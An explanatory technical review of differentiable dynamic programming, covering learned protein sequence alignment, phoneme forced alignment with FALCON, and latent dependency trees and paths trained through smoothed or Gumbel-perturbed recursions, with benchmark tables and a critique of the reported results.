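| C–C | 2 | 0.177 |
| W–W, K–C | 1 | 0.065 |
| K–W, C–C | 1 | 0.065 |
| one mismatched pair (four alignments) | −1 | 0.009 each |

The soft alignment matrix gives the probability of each match:

| | W | C |
|---|---|---|
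| W | 0.723 | 0.009 |
| K | 0.074 | 0.074 |
| C | 0.009 | 0.723 |

The row for K adds up to about 0.15, so K stays unmatched with a probability of about 0.85. In soft-DTW, every row adds up to at least 1.

The order of gaps causes another counting problem. The simple Needleman–Wunsch recursion has 25 paths for these two chains but only 10 sets of matches. The alignment with no matches appears ten times, because the program can skip the five residues in ten orders. A given number of skipped residues has the most possible orders when half come from each protein, which favors paths near the diagonal of the table. Petti and colleagues' program has an option that corrects a bias toward the diagonal.

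### Learning from known alignments

Traditional programs take match scores from a fixed table such as BLOSUM, which gives each pair of amino acids the same score wherever they occur. Petti and colleagues give the example of serine, which is small and hydrophilic. On a protein's wet surface, evolution tends to replace it with other hydrophilic residues, but where space is tight inside the protein, only another small residue may fit. A protein language model can take this context into account because it represents each residue by a vector that depends on the rest of the chain. It learns by predicting hidden residues in millions of sequences.

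*Protein remote homology detection and structural alignment using deep learning* (Hamamsy, Morton and colleagues, 2023) uses such vectors in DeepBLAST. A pretrained language model, kept fixed, feeds convolutional layers that produce a match score and a gap score for every pair of positions. A Needleman–Wunsch dynamic program smoothed with log-sum-exp then returns the expected path. The training targets came from TM-align, which aligns proteins by superimposing their known structures. The loss compares the expected path with the target cell by cell, so training needs the path gradient. Hamamsy and colleagues found that cross-entropy gave more reasonable alignments than the Euclidean distance that Mensch and Blondel had proposed.

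DeepBLAST's expected path is only approximately a table of match probabilities, because its recursion adds a cell's match score even when the path enters that cell through a gap. When K is skipped in the example, the path still passes through the cell for K and W, so that cell gets mass although the two residues aren't matched. This is probably why Petti and colleagues objected that the output of an earlier version "cannot be interpreted as an expected alignment".

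The tests used two collections of difficult protein pairs with hand-made structural alignments. Malidup contains distant relatives, and Malisam contains unrelated proteins with similar shapes. The F1 scores here are for matched pairs of residues:

| Method | Input | Malidup F1 | Malisam F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needleman–Wunsch | sequence | 0.098 | 0.025 |
| Smith–Waterman | sequence | 0.114 | 0.031 |
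| DeepBLAST | sequence | 0.265 | 0.066 |
| TM-align | structure | 0.576 | 0.393 |
| Dali | structure | 0.791 | 0.619 |

DeepBLAST more than doubled the scores of the older sequence methods but remained far behind the programs that use structures. On held-out alignments from TM-align, its median precision and recall were both 87 percent, so it did much better on data like its training set. Hamamsy and colleagues report that it struggles with large insertions and deletions, and they suggest separate penalties for opening and extending gaps. The training data may also contribute to this problem, because they excluded every alignment with more than ten gaps in a row. The paper gives the training set size as 1.5 million alignments in one place and 5 million in another.

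DEDAL, published by Llinares-López, Berthet and colleagues in 2022, trains its own language model on 30 million sequences and learns match scores and gap penalties from pairs of related proteins with known alignments. Petti and colleagues describe its training as differentiable Smith–Waterman with a Fenchel–Young loss. Training with such a loss requires an average alignment, which can come from a smoothed recursion or from random perturbations of the scores, but it does not require the path gradient. Once trained, DEDAL aligns sequences with the ordinary hard Smith–Waterman algorithm.

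According to *Deep-learning language models help to improve protein sequence alignment* (2023), a summary of the DEDAL work, the method improved alignments of distant relatives by up to threefold. A later test by Iovino and Ye was less favorable. They compared it with a method that involves no alignment training at all. It takes vectors from ProtT5, a general protein language model, multiplies their cosine similarity by 10 to get match scores, and runs hard Smith–Waterman. The table shows the average share of reference matches that each method recovered on five sets from the BAliBASE benchmark:

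| Identical residues | Average sequence length | BLOSUM | DEDAL | ProtT5, no alignment training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 20% | 309 | 0.220 | 0.413 | 0.590 |
| 20–40% | 387 | 0.626 | 0.648 | 0.844 |
| under 20% | 702 | 0.276 | 0.092 | 0.461 |
| 20–40% | 462 | 0.594 | 0.377 | 0.755 |
| 40–80% | 501 | 0.874 | 0.203 | 0.940 |

DEDAL nearly doubled BLOSUM's score on the shorter twilight-zone proteins, but its accuracy fell sharply on alignments longer than 500 positions, even for similar proteins that BLOSUM aligned well. The comparison doesn't rule out a benefit from alignment training, because ProtT5 is a much larger model and was trained on over 7 billion sequences. The untrained method's accuracy also depends heavily on the language model. With vectors from ESM-2, another large language model, it scored only 0.336 on the first set, below DEDAL.

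### Alignments that feed another model

DeepBLAST and DEDAL produce an alignment as their final output. Petti and colleagues put the alignment in the middle of a larger model, which they trained without any correct alignments.

Their first task was contact prediction, which means working out which residues touch each other when a protein folds. The evidence comes from a multiple sequence alignment, which lines up many related proteins so that each column holds corresponding residues. If two residues touch, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, so their columns vary together. Researchers usually build the alignment first and then fit a statistical model to it. SMURF, the system of Petti and colleagues, learns both together:

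1. A convolutional layer turns each residue and its neighbors into a vector of 512 numbers. The dot product of two vectors is their match score.
2. A Smith–Waterman program smoothed with log-sum-exp aligns every sequence to one reference protein.
3. The soft alignments go to the contact model. Each reference position receives a weighted mix of residues. If WC is the reference in the earlier example, its first position receives 0.72 of W, 0.07 of K and 0.01 of C.
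4. The contact model predicts residues that the program has hidden, and the prediction error trains both the contact model and the match scores.

*learnMSA2*, a 2024 paper on a multiple alignment method, notes that considering every combination of positions across many sequences is computationally infeasible. Aligning each sequence to one reference keeps the work manageable.

A first training phase only encourages each column to contain one or a few kinds of residue, so the match scores are already reasonable when contact training begins. Skipping this phase made the results worse, as did replacing the smoothed Smith–Waterman program with a simpler soft matching procedure.

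The baseline was nearly the same contact model with a fixed alignment from HHblits, a standard program. Petti and colleagues scored the predicted contacts by the area under an accuracy curve, which is at most 1. The median improvement was 0.007 across 193 protein families, 0.002 for families with at most 128 sequences, and 0.02 across 17 RNA families. End-to-end training therefore helped only slightly, and it required a separate training run for each family.

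The learned alignments were also more consistent than those from HHblits. Petti and colleagues extracted pairs of sequences from the alignments and scored them with BLOSUM, and the pairs from the learned alignments scored higher. Families with larger gains in consistency tended to have slightly larger gains in contact prediction. This is indirect evidence of accuracy, since a consistent alignment can still be wrong.

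### Better structures from worse alignments

In the second experiment, Petti and colleagues connected the same alignment layer to AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from a multiple alignment. They left AlphaFold unchanged and adjusted the match scores to maximize its confidence in its prediction. They tested four protein domains, which they chose because AlphaFold's predictions for them were especially sensitive to the alignment. For each domain, they ran the optimization 180 times with different settings and kept the result with the highest confidence.

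Confidence rose for all four, and the predicted structure improved for three. The table shows the typical distance between predicted and true atom positions, in ångströms (ten-billionths of a meter), for those three. The last column shows what happened when Petti and colleagues kept the standard alignment but removed the most distant sequences:

| Domain | Standard alignment | Learned alignment | Standard, distant sequences removed |
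|---|---|---|---|
| T1039-D1 | 7.62 | 2.66 | 2.79 |
| T1064-D1 | 3.46 | 1.47 | 12.11 |
| T1070-D1 | 9.91 | 2.75 | 4.51 |

The learned alignments themselves were poor. They scattered a motif that the standard program had lined up correctly, and they aligned some nearly identical sequences in completely different ways. The learned alignments also had much lower BLOSUM scores than the standard ones, the opposite of the result for SMURF.

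One possible explanation is that a bad alignment makes AlphaFold ignore unhelpful sequences. This fits T1039-D1, where keeping only the closest relative worked almost as well as the learned alignment, but not T1064-D1, where removing two sequences that were almost certainly unrelated to the protein made the standard prediction far worse.

The two experiments differ in what the loss rewards. SMURF's contact model can predict hidden residues well only if its columns line up, so its loss favors consistent alignments. AlphaFold's confidence can rise for reasons other than consistency, and the optimization exploits them, much as an adversarial image can make a classifier confident in a wrong label. Petti and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for inconsistent alignments.

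### Learned alignment in 2025 and 2026

Several newer systems no longer train through a smoothed dynamic program. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *OTalign*, use optimal transport, which treats alignment as moving mass from the residues of one protein to those of the other. Let Γ(i, j) be the mass moved from residue i to residue j, and let C(i, j) be 1 minus the cosine similarity of their language-model vectors. The method minimizes

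the sum of Γ(i, j) · C(i, j) + ε · KL(Γ) + τ · ( KL(row sums of Γ) + KL(column sums of Γ) )

where each KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from an even spread. The ε term smooths the result, as an entropy penalty does. The τ term charges for residues that send or receive too little or too much, so a lower τ makes gaps cheaper. The solver repeatedly rescales the rows and columns, which suits graphics processors because it can update many cells at once.

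This objective does not require the matches to appear in the same order in both proteins. OTalign enforces the order afterward by converting Γ into match scores and position-specific gap penalties for an ordinary hard Needleman–Wunsch program. Training compares Γ with a target from TM-align, so the gradient does not pass through the dynamic program.

Kim, Bae and colleagues also retested DeepBLAST. These are F1 scores on two parts of SABmark, a benchmark of distantly related proteins:

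| Method | Language model | Superfamily | Twilight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needleman–Wunsch | none | 0.334 | 0.118 |
| HHalign | none | 0.454 | 0.196 |
| DeepBLAST | ProtT5 | 0.518 | 0.283 |
| OTalign | ESM-1b | 0.417 | 0.189 |
| OTalign | ProtT5 | 0.565 | 0.330 |
| OTalign | Ankh-Large | 0.594 | 0.358 |

With the same language model, OTalign scores about 0.05 higher than DeepBLAST on both parts. Training ESM-1b through the transport step raised its Superfamily score by 30.5 percent, to about 0.54, still below the score of ProtT5 without such training. Here too, the choice of language model matters at least as much as training the alignment.

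In a further test, better alignments did lead to better structure predictions. AlphaFold 2 can use the known structure of a related protein as a template. Kim, Bae and colleagues realigned the templates for 17 domains and improved 13 of the predictions. The average TM-score, a measure of structural similarity from 0 to 1, rose from 0.481 to 0.501. The largest gain, from 0.630 to 0.751, came when OTalign ranked a more suitable template first. Unlike Petti and colleagues, they did not optimize the alignments to raise AlphaFold's confidence, so the gains could not have come from exploiting its weaknesses in this way.

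*Fast and Interpretable Protein Substructure Alignment via Optimal Transport* (2025) and *LieOTAlign* (2025) apply optimal transport to protein structures. *SoftAlign* (2025) follows the structure aligner that Trinquier, Petti and colleagues presented in *SWAMPNN*. SoftAlign offers both Smith–Waterman and a simpler softmax-based matching step that gave promising results for detecting similar structures. Finding relatives in a database may not require alignment. In *PROTOCOL*, Cohn, Gumaste and colleagues (2026) match each residue to the most similar one anywhere in the other protein and add up the similarities. Their method found distant relatives better than the alignment-based methods they tested.

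The smoothed recursion remains in use even where no gradient passes through it. LoL-align, the 2026 program of Reifenrath and colleagues, aligns known or predicted structures and uses the match probabilities from the forward and backward passes to select reliable residue pairs. Starting from a short matching stretch, it scores the remaining pairs by how well their distances to the selected residues agree in the two proteins. It then recomputes the probabilities, adds every pair whose probability is within 0.1 of the highest, and repeats until it finds no more. In a search for distantly related proteins, its average sensitivity was 7.3 percent higher than Dali's and 9.9 percent higher than TM-align's. On full-length proteins, it ran about 20 times faster than Dali and 5 times faster than TM-align.

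## Finding phoneme boundaries in speech

Forced alignment takes a recording and its transcript and finds when each word or sound begins. Linguists use it to study pronunciation, and developers use it to build speech synthesizers. The most detailed form locates phonemes, the individual sounds that distinguish words, such as the "t" and "e" in "test". The Montreal Forced Aligner, an older statistical program, is still among the most accurate tools, as Weber, Zehavi and colleagues (2026) note in *Multilingual Word-Level Forced Alignment with Self-Supervised Representations and Learned Dynamic Programming*. Networks trained with CTC are often worse at timing because they tend to mark each label with a brief spike in probability.

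FALCON, which Rousso, Cohen and Keshet released in June 2026, ends in a smoothed dynamic program so that errors in the predicted times can train the whole network. Its developers call it fully differentiable. The recursion is, but the backtracking rounds each predicted time to a whole frame before moving to the next phoneme, so it follows one path through the table instead of spreading probability over all paths. The reported temperature also makes it doubtful that any useful gradient passes through the decoder.

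### Two encoders and a table of segments

FALCON divides the recording into 10-millisecond frames. A convolutional encoder turns the sound wave into one vector per frame, and a contrastive loss trains it to separate the steady part of a phoneme from the transitions between phonemes. A recurrent encoder then reads these vectors in both directions and estimates which of 39 phonemes each frame contains.

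The decoder already knows the order of the phonemes. For each phoneme i, start frame s and end frame t, it computes a segment score D(i, t, s). This is a weighted sum of how much frame s looks like a boundary and how well the frames up to t match the phoneme. The forward recursion is

V(i, t, s) = D(i, t, s) + γ · log( the sum of exp( V(i−1, s, r)/γ ) over all r < s )

Here r is the start of the previous phoneme, which ends where phoneme i begins. V(i, t, s) is therefore the smoothed best score over all ways of placing the earlier boundaries.

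The table is large because it covers every pair of a start and an end. Sentences in TIMIT, a standard corpus of read English, average about three seconds, or 300 frames, which gives about 45,000 pairs for each phoneme. The sum over r doesn't depend on t, so a program can compute it once for each s and reuse it. Even so, Rousso and colleagues report that the decoder slows training, and they suggest restricting the search to plausible durations. A limit of half a second per phoneme would leave fewer than 15,000 pairs.

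### Backtracking with rounded averages

Backtracking starts with the last phoneme, which ends at the last frame. Given the end t of phoneme i, the program applies a softmax to the possible starts and takes their average:

α(s) = exp( V(i, t, s)/γ ) / the sum of exp( V(i, t, s′)/γ ) over all s′ < t

ŷᵢ = the sum of α(s) · s over all s < t

It rounds ŷᵢ to the nearest frame, uses that frame as the end of phoneme i−1 and repeats the step. The training loss includes the squared difference between ŷᵢ and the hand-marked time.

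The probabilities α(s) form a proper soft backpointer. They give the chance of each start if phoneme i ends at t, accounting for every arrangement of the earlier phonemes. Full mass propagation would use the soft backpointers for all possible ends, weighting each by its path mass, whereas FALCON uses only the one at the rounded average.

Rounding also blocks gradients, since a small change in the average usually leaves the rounded frame unchanged. The gradient from an error in ŷᵢ still reaches the scores of phoneme i and earlier phonemes, which enter through V, but not the scores of later phonemes, which affect ŷᵢ only through the rounded end. In the true expected path, each boundary depends on the scores on both sides of it.

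Suppose a recording has 20 frames and three phonemes, and therefore two boundaries. The middle phoneme scores 10 if it runs from frame 10 to 13 or from frame 14 to 17, and every other segment scores 0. At γ = 1, these two alignments each have a probability of 0.498, and the other 169 have a combined probability of 0.004.

| | Start of phoneme 2 | Start of phoneme 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One good alignment | 10 | 13 |
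| The other good alignment | 14 | 17 |
| Average with full mass propagation | 11.98 | 14.99 |
| FALCON's procedure | 7.5 | 14.99 |

FALCON's average for the last boundary is exact because the end of the recording is certain, but it rounds to frame 15, which neither good alignment uses. FALCON then treats frame 15 as certain, although the probability that phoneme 2 ends there is 0.0003. All 14 possible starts for a segment ending at frame 15 score equally badly, so their average is 7.5, well before the start in either good alignment. Full propagation instead assigns half the probability to frame 13 and half to frame 17, and traces each half back to its own start.

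Even the correct averages don't describe a likely alignment, since the pair (12, 15) has a probability of 0.00002. If the hand-marked boundaries were 12 and 15, the squared error on the averages would be almost zero despite that low probability. A loss on the path masses would reflect the low probability. The negative logarithm of the mass at the marked frame is 8.1 if the third phoneme starts at frame 15, compared with 0.7 if it starts at frame 13.

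Averaging can still improve the usual accuracy measure, the share of boundaries placed within a given distance of the hand-marked ones. If the hand-marked boundary is equally likely to be at frame 13 or frame 17, which are 40 ms apart, the average is frame 15. This is 20 ms from each, so it always counts as correct within 25 ms but never within 10 ms. Choosing one of the two frames would be exactly right half the time and 40 ms off otherwise, so it would count as correct half the time at either tolerance.

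### A temperature of 10⁻²⁰

Rousso and colleagues give the temperature as γ = 10⁻²⁰. They chose it by experiment and report that moderate changes made little difference. They cite Cuturi and Blondel for the range of values, but the soft-DTW experiments described earlier used temperatures of 0.001 and above, so 10⁻²⁰ may be a misprint. MLSpeech's *FALCON*, the model card for the trained networks, mentions stored hyperparameters and peak-detection parameters but gives no temperature.

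At γ = 10⁻²⁰, the softmax is a hard choice in ordinary computer arithmetic. Neighboring 32-bit numbers near 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart, so two unequal scores of that size differ by at least roughly that much. Dividing that difference by γ gives 10¹³, and exp(−10¹³) rounds to zero. With 64-bit numbers, the smallest difference after division is about 20,000, which still gives zero. One start therefore gets a probability of exactly 1 unless two scores are identical. The average start is then already a whole frame, so rounding doesn't change it and the decoder performs ordinary backtracking. This would also explain why moderate changes to γ had no effect, since 10⁻¹⁹ and 10⁻²¹ lead to the same choices.

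The slope of the average start with respect to V(i, t, s) is

α(s) · (s − ŷᵢ) / γ

For every start that isn't selected, α(s) is zero. For the selected start, s equals ŷᵢ, so the difference is zero. The squared error on the boundary times therefore gives zero gradient for the encoders and for the weights in the segment score. If frames 13 and 17 tied exactly, the slope for frame 17 would be 10²⁰, which is no more useful for training than zero.

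A loss on the best score would still work at this temperature, but FALCON's decoder loss compares times, so it needs the path gradient. If the reported temperature is right, the encoders must learn from losses that bypass backtracking.

The choice of contrastive loss has a large effect. When Rousso and colleagues replaced the original loss with InfoNCE, a common alternative, and kept the same architecture, accuracy within 25 ms on TIMIT fell from 83.88 to 36.93 percent.

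### Accuracy on English and other languages

Rousso and colleagues trained and tested FALCON on TIMIT and on Buckeye, a corpus of conversational English. The table shows the percentage of phoneme boundaries within each distance of the hand-marked time:

| Corpus | Aligner | 10 ms | 25 ms | 50 ms | 100 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIMIT | Montreal | 38.6 | 72.3 | 81.1 | 84.6 |
| TIMIT | FALCON | 37.66 | 83.88 | 94.85 | 98.62 |
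| Buckeye | Montreal | 35.3 | 60.6 | 68.9 | 72.7 |
| Buckeye | FALCON | 29.69 | 69.93 | 90.07 | 97.40 |

FALCON is well ahead at tolerances of 25 ms and above, but within 10 ms the Montreal aligner is slightly better on TIMIT and clearly better on Buckeye. Rousso and colleagues attribute FALCON's weaker results within 10 ms to its 10 ms frames. They also write that all reported results come from the training set. They probably meant "test set", since they describe a separate test split, but the statement leaves some doubt about the figures.

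The comparison may exaggerate the Montreal aligner's timing errors. On TIMIT, it placed 97.4 percent of word boundaries within 100 ms but only 84.6 percent of phoneme boundaries. Large timing errors should be uncommon inside words whose edges are correct, so the gap more likely arises because its dictionary pronunciations sometimes differ from the sounds the annotators marked.

The word-level test is fairer because both aligners used the same procedure to turn words into phonemes. FALCON placed 81.79 percent of TIMIT word boundaries within 25 ms, compared with 72.8 percent for the Montreal aligner. Within 10 ms, the figures were 49.22 and 41.6 percent. Within 100 ms, FALCON led by only about one percentage point.

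FALCON can align other languages without further training by mapping their phonemes to the closest English ones. A version trained on both English corpora placed 49.07 percent of German phoneme boundaries within 25 ms, compared with 45.83 percent for the Montreal aligner. The gap was wider in Dutch, at 51.17 percent compared with 21.80 percent. But the Montreal aligner placed only 19 percent of Dutch word boundaries within 100 ms, compared with 94.3 percent in German, so something other than fine timing probably went wrong in the Dutch test.

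### Hard and soft decoders compared

To measure the decoder's contribution, Rousso and colleagues tested other ways of choosing the boundaries on TIMIT. Peak detection marks the frames where the boundary signal reaches a local maximum. The second column shows whether the system included the recurrent encoder.

| Method | Recurrent encoder | 10 ms | 25 ms | 50 ms | 100 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
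| Hard recursion | no | 20.9 | 40.2 | 59.05 | 77.79 |
| Hard recursion | yes | 27.9 | 49.06 | 66.11 | 82.38 |
| Peak detection | no | 24.7 | 62.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 |
| Soft recursion | yes | 37.66 | 83.88 | 94.85 | 98.62 |

In Rousso and colleagues' results, peak detection beats the hard recursion by 13 points at a tolerance of 25 ms, even when only the hard recursion has the recurrent encoder. It also beats the soft recursion at 50 and 100 ms. These results contradict the paper's claims that the hard recursion improves on peak detection and that the soft recursion is the most accurate at every tolerance.

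The test may favor peak detection, which doesn't have to return one boundary per phoneme and so can mark too many. If the test compares each true boundary with the nearest peak, extra peaks make a match within 50 ms more likely. A measure that also penalized false boundaries would show whether peak detection benefits from this.

The soft recursion scores 35 points higher than the hard one within 25 ms, which shows that the complete system works better than the version with a hard decoder, but not that smoothing is the reason. At γ = 10⁻²⁰, the two decoders would return the same boundaries from the same scores, except in exact ties. So either the encoders or score weights differed between the two tests, or the real temperature was higher.

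Running hard backtracking on the trained FALCON network's scores would distinguish these possibilities. Retraining the network without the loss on boundary times would show how much that loss contributes.

The hard baseline is also weak compared with earlier work. In *Phoneme Alignment Based on Discriminative Learning* (2005), Keshet, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues presented a hard dynamic program that combined seven scores, including typical phoneme durations and changes in speaking rate. They learned the seven weights by running the program on one training sentence at a time, then moving the weights toward the scores of the correct alignment and away from those of the predicted one. This update resembles the tagging gradient, with the single best path in place of the expected path, so it needs no derivative of the backtracking step.

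That program placed 79.7 percent of TIMIT boundaries within 10 ms and 92.1 percent within 20 ms. FALCON placed 74.7 percent within 20 ms. The two tests used different phoneme sets and may have used different test sentences, so the gap is only approximate. The older program also used 10 ms frames, so frame length alone is unlikely to explain FALCON's low accuracy within 10 ms. Keshet and colleagues got the same results whether they trained the weights on 50 sentences or on about 3,100.

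The word aligner of Weber and colleagues, a group that includes Rousso and Keshet, offers a more recent comparison. It also uses a hard dynamic program, and the researchers trained its encoder separately because they could not differentiate through the decoder. To link the two, they ran the decoder after each round of encoder fine-tuning and used its accuracy to decide when to stop. These are the percentages of word boundaries within each distance:

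| Corpus | Aligner | 10 ms | 25 ms | 50 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIMIT | Weber and colleagues, hard | 58.0 | 81.3 | 91.6 |
| TIMIT | FALCON | 49.22 | 81.79 | 93.04 |
| Buckeye | Weber and colleagues, hard | 49.7 | 73.2 | 86.7 |
| Buckeye | FALCON | 50.06 | 77.85 | 91.51 |

On TIMIT, the hard decoder is nearly 9 points better at a 10 ms tolerance and about equal at 25 ms. FALCON does better on conversational speech. The systems differ in more than their decoders. Weber and colleagues started from a speech model pretrained on more than 1,100 languages and trained it on word boundaries. FALCON learned only from phoneme boundaries and used a pronunciation dictionary to find the words.

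## Learning trees and paths that are never observed

FALCON learned from boundaries that people had marked by hand, but in some tasks nobody has marked the structure. For example, one network might build a tree over a sentence and pass it to a second network, which answers a question about the sentence. The only training signal is then the error in the answer. The path gradient can carry this error back to the first network, which learns to build trees that help the second network answer, whether or not they reflect the sentence's grammar.

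### How a fraction can carry a message

A two-word sentence in which one word depends on the other has two possible trees, one with each word as the head. Suppose the question has four possible answers, and the first network has enough layers to find the right one by itself. It can then encode the answer by giving the first tree a weight of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, and the second network can learn to decode it. The training loss becomes low, although the weights have nothing to do with grammar.

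A discrete tree can distinguish only two answers here. If the program switches to the more probable tree after training, all four codes become the same tree and the message is lost, which is an extreme case of the train-test gap.

### A parser with noise in its scores

Corro and Titov (2019), in *Learning Latent Trees with Stochastic Perturbations and Differentiable Dynamic Programming*, trained a parser without any example trees. It produces dependency trees, which link each word to the word it depends on, called its head. The trees must be projective, meaning that one can draw the links, or arcs, above the sentence without any of them crossing. Each training step works as follows:

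1. A network scores every possible arc between two words, and the program adds a random number to each score.
2. A softened version of Eisner's algorithm, a dynamic program from 1996 for finding the best projective tree, turns the scores into a tree.
3. A graph network updates each word's vector using the vectors of its head and its dependents.
4. The error in the final answer passes back through all of these steps to the arc scores.

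Eisner's algorithm fills a table of spans, or stretches of neighboring words. To add an arc between the two end words of a span, it tries every point at which the span could split into two shorter ones and keeps the best. Corro and Titov replace this choice with a softmax over the split points. The backward pass differs slightly from the one for paths. A tree continues in both halves of a split, so each half receives the split point's full share of the mass. An arc's weight in the soft tree is the mass that reaches the cell where the algorithm adds the arc.

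In the published algorithm, each cell stores the softmax-weighted average of its options instead of their log-sum-exp. For options worth 5 and 4.5, the average is 4.81 and the log-sum-exp is 5.47. The result is still an average of valid trees, but the probabilities differ from those of the Gibbs distribution.

The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, which one can sample by computing −log(−log U) for a uniformly random U between 0 and 1. This noise makes a fractional code hard to read. In the two-word example, each tree has two arcs, counting the one that marks the main word, so the noise changes the difference between the two trees' scores by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 2.6. At γ = 1, the codes 0.6 and 0.9 correspond to score differences of 0.4 and 2.2, so the noise largely hides which one the parser sent. A score difference of 10 is still detectable,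 but the soft tree then puts at least 0.95 of its weight on the higher-scoring tree in 99 percent of samples. The noise therefore pushes the parser toward trees that are almost discrete.

Sampling also avoids an impractical sum over all trees. The graph network's answer depends on the whole tree, so an exact average over answers would require running the network once per tree, and a ten-word sentence has 690,690 projective trees. Corro and Titov instead maximize the average log probability of the correct answer over sampled trees, which is a lower bound on the log of its average probability over all trees.

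### Soft and discrete trees in the forward pass

Corro and Titov compared two ways of using the softened parser. With forward relaxation, the graph network receives the soft tree, and the gradient passes back through the same soft computation. With backward relaxation, a form of straight-through estimation, the graph network receives a discrete tree, and only the backward pass uses the soft one.

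They tested both on ListOps, a set of nested expressions such as (MAX 2 9 (MIN 4 7) 0) whose correct structure is known. The task was to label each operation with its number of operands, which is four for MAX and two for MIN in this example. In the reference tree, each operation has an arc to each of its operands and one to its closing bracket, so its number of operands is its number of outgoing arcs minus one. The graph network received the same vector for every symbol, so the tree was its only source of information. Given the reference trees, it labeled every operation correctly.

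The parser, by contrast, read the whole expression with a recurrent network. The table shows the results with discrete trees at test time:

| Noise in training | Relaxation | Correct labels | Arcs matching the reference tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | forward | 98.1% | 83.2% |
| no | backward | 70.8% | 33.9% |
| yes | forward | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| yes | backward | 77.0% | 83.2% |

Forward relaxation was far better both with and without noise, even though the graph network was trained on soft trees and tested on discrete ones. With noise, it recovered the reference trees almost perfectly, and four of five runs matched more than 99.7 percent of the arcs.

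Two of the versions matched the same share of arcs, 83.2 percent, but the noise-free version labeled 98.1 percent of the operations correctly and the other only 77.0 percent. The wrong arcs in the noise-free version must therefore still have contained the information the graph network needed. For example, five arcs leaving MAX give the right count wherever they end. Corro and Titov suspect that the recurrent network solved the task itself and encoded the answer in the tree. The test trees were discrete, so any such encoding must have been in the choice of arcs, not in fractional weights. Making the trees discrete therefore doesn't stop the recurrent network from passing the answer through the tree.

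The noise-free versions also converged much faster, which Corro and Titov take as a further sign of such a shortcut. They suggest that noise slows training but makes the parser explore more trees.

The set of allowed structures matters too. *Gradient Estimation with Stochastic Softmax Tricks* (2020) also trains on noisy soft structures and tests on discrete ones. In one experiment on recovering a hidden graph, a version restricted to spanning trees, which connect all the nodes without cycles, scored 91 percent, while a version that fixed only the number of edges scored 41 percent. In an easier setting, both scored at least 98 percent.

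### Latent trees on real sentences

Real sentences are a harder test because a useful tree doesn't have to match the sentence's grammar. Corro and Titov used their parser for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On the test set of MultiNLI, which covers several genres, accuracy rose from 68.1 percent without a tree to 73.0 percent with a learned tree and two graph layers. On SNLI, which is based on image captions, it rose from 84.4 to 86.2 percent.

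They also replaced the tree with simpler structures. These are percentages of correct answers on MultiNLI's development data:

| Structure | Graph layers | Genres in the training data | New genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.5 | 68.9 |
| Each word linked to the next | 1 | 71.2 | 71.8 |
| Each word linked to the next | 2 | 72.3 | 71.1 |
| Any head for each word | 1 | 69.0 | 69.4 |
| Any head for each word | 2 | 68.7 | 69.6 |
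| Projective tree | 1 | 71.9 | 71.7 |
| Projective tree | 2 | 73.2 | 72.9 |

The tree constraint clearly helps, since allowing each word to have any head adds at most 0.7 points. But a fixed chain, which needs no parser, gives 3.8 of the 4.7 points that the two-layer tree gains on familiar genres. Corro and Titov call the chain substantially less accurate, yet with one layer it does as well as the tree on new genres. Most of the benefit seems to come from adding information from neighboring words to each word's vector.

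The trees look much like chains. In the examples that Corro and Titov examined, the parser divided sentences into segments and used only left-to-right arcs, which does not match English grammar.

On a sentiment task, learned trees gave 84.6 percent accuracy, compared with 83.8 percent for trees from a standard parser and 83.1 percent for a simple model based on word pairs. The differences are so small that Corro and Titov question whether this task is suitable for testing learned structure. The added training time was modest. One pass over the SNLI training data took 470 seconds, compared with 330 seconds when each word could choose any head.

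### A hidden path inside an autoencoder

In *Latent Optimal Paths by Gumbel Propagation for Variational Bayesian Dynamic Programming*, Niu, Walder and colleagues (2024) use a variational autoencoder with no soft structures in the forward pass. A variational autoencoder has an encoder that turns data into a distribution over hidden variables and a decoder that reconstructs the data from a sample. Here, the hidden variable is a path with a Gibbs distribution. For speech, the path assigns each short frame of sound to a phoneme.

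Their derivation begins by adding independent Gumbel noise to the score of every complete path, after dividing the scores by γ. The path with the highest noisy score then follows the Gibbs distribution exactly. The Gumbel distribution makes it unnecessary to list the paths. Each Gumbel variable has a location, which says where its distribution is centered, and adding a constant shifts the location by that amount. The largest of several independent Gumbel variables is another Gumbel variable, whose location is the log-sum-exp of the original locations. The best noisy score at node i therefore has the location

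μᵢ = log( the sum of exp( μⱼ + θᵢⱼ/γ ) over the parents j of i )

with μ₁ = 0. This is the usual forward recursion for the smoothed best score, divided by γ. In the five-node graph at γ = 5, the end node has a location of about 6.3, a fifth of its smoothed score of 31.7. The probability that the best noisy path arrives through parent j is the soft backpointer qᵢⱼ.

The program computes the locations once and then samples a path with the backward random walk described earlier, so it never draws Gumbel noise. Corro and Titov add noise to arcs rather than complete trees, so their samples only approximate the Gibbs distribution. In the two-word example, a tree with a lead of 2 has a probability of 0.88 under the Gibbs distribution but is chosen with a probability of only 0.79 when the noise is on the arcs.

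Training a variational autoencoder also requires a measure of how far the encoder's distribution has moved from a reference distribution, called the prior. Niu and colleagues derive an exact formula for this Kullback–Leibler divergence between two Gibbs distributions on the same graph:

μₙ(prior) − μₙ + the sum of eᵢⱼ · ( θᵢⱼ − θᵢⱼ(prior) ) / γ over all edges

Here eᵢⱼ is the path mass under the encoder's distribution. If the prior for the five-node graph gives its three paths equal probability, the divergence is 1.10 − 6.35 + 5.64, or about 0.39. In text-to-speech, the prior must be computed from the text alone, before the length of the recording is known, so Niu and colleagues modeled the prior with another network in their speech system.

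### Learning from sampled paths

The decoder receives one discrete path, which rules out a fractional code but also blocks ordinary backpropagation. Niu and colleagues use REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning. It multiplies the log probability that the decoder assigns to the data by the gradient of the log probability of the sampled path. For a Gibbs distribution, that second factor is

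( sampled path − expected path ) / γ

This has the same form as the gradient for tagging, with the sampled path in place of the correct one. On average, the estimate equals the true gradient, unlike the surrogate gradients of straight-through methods.

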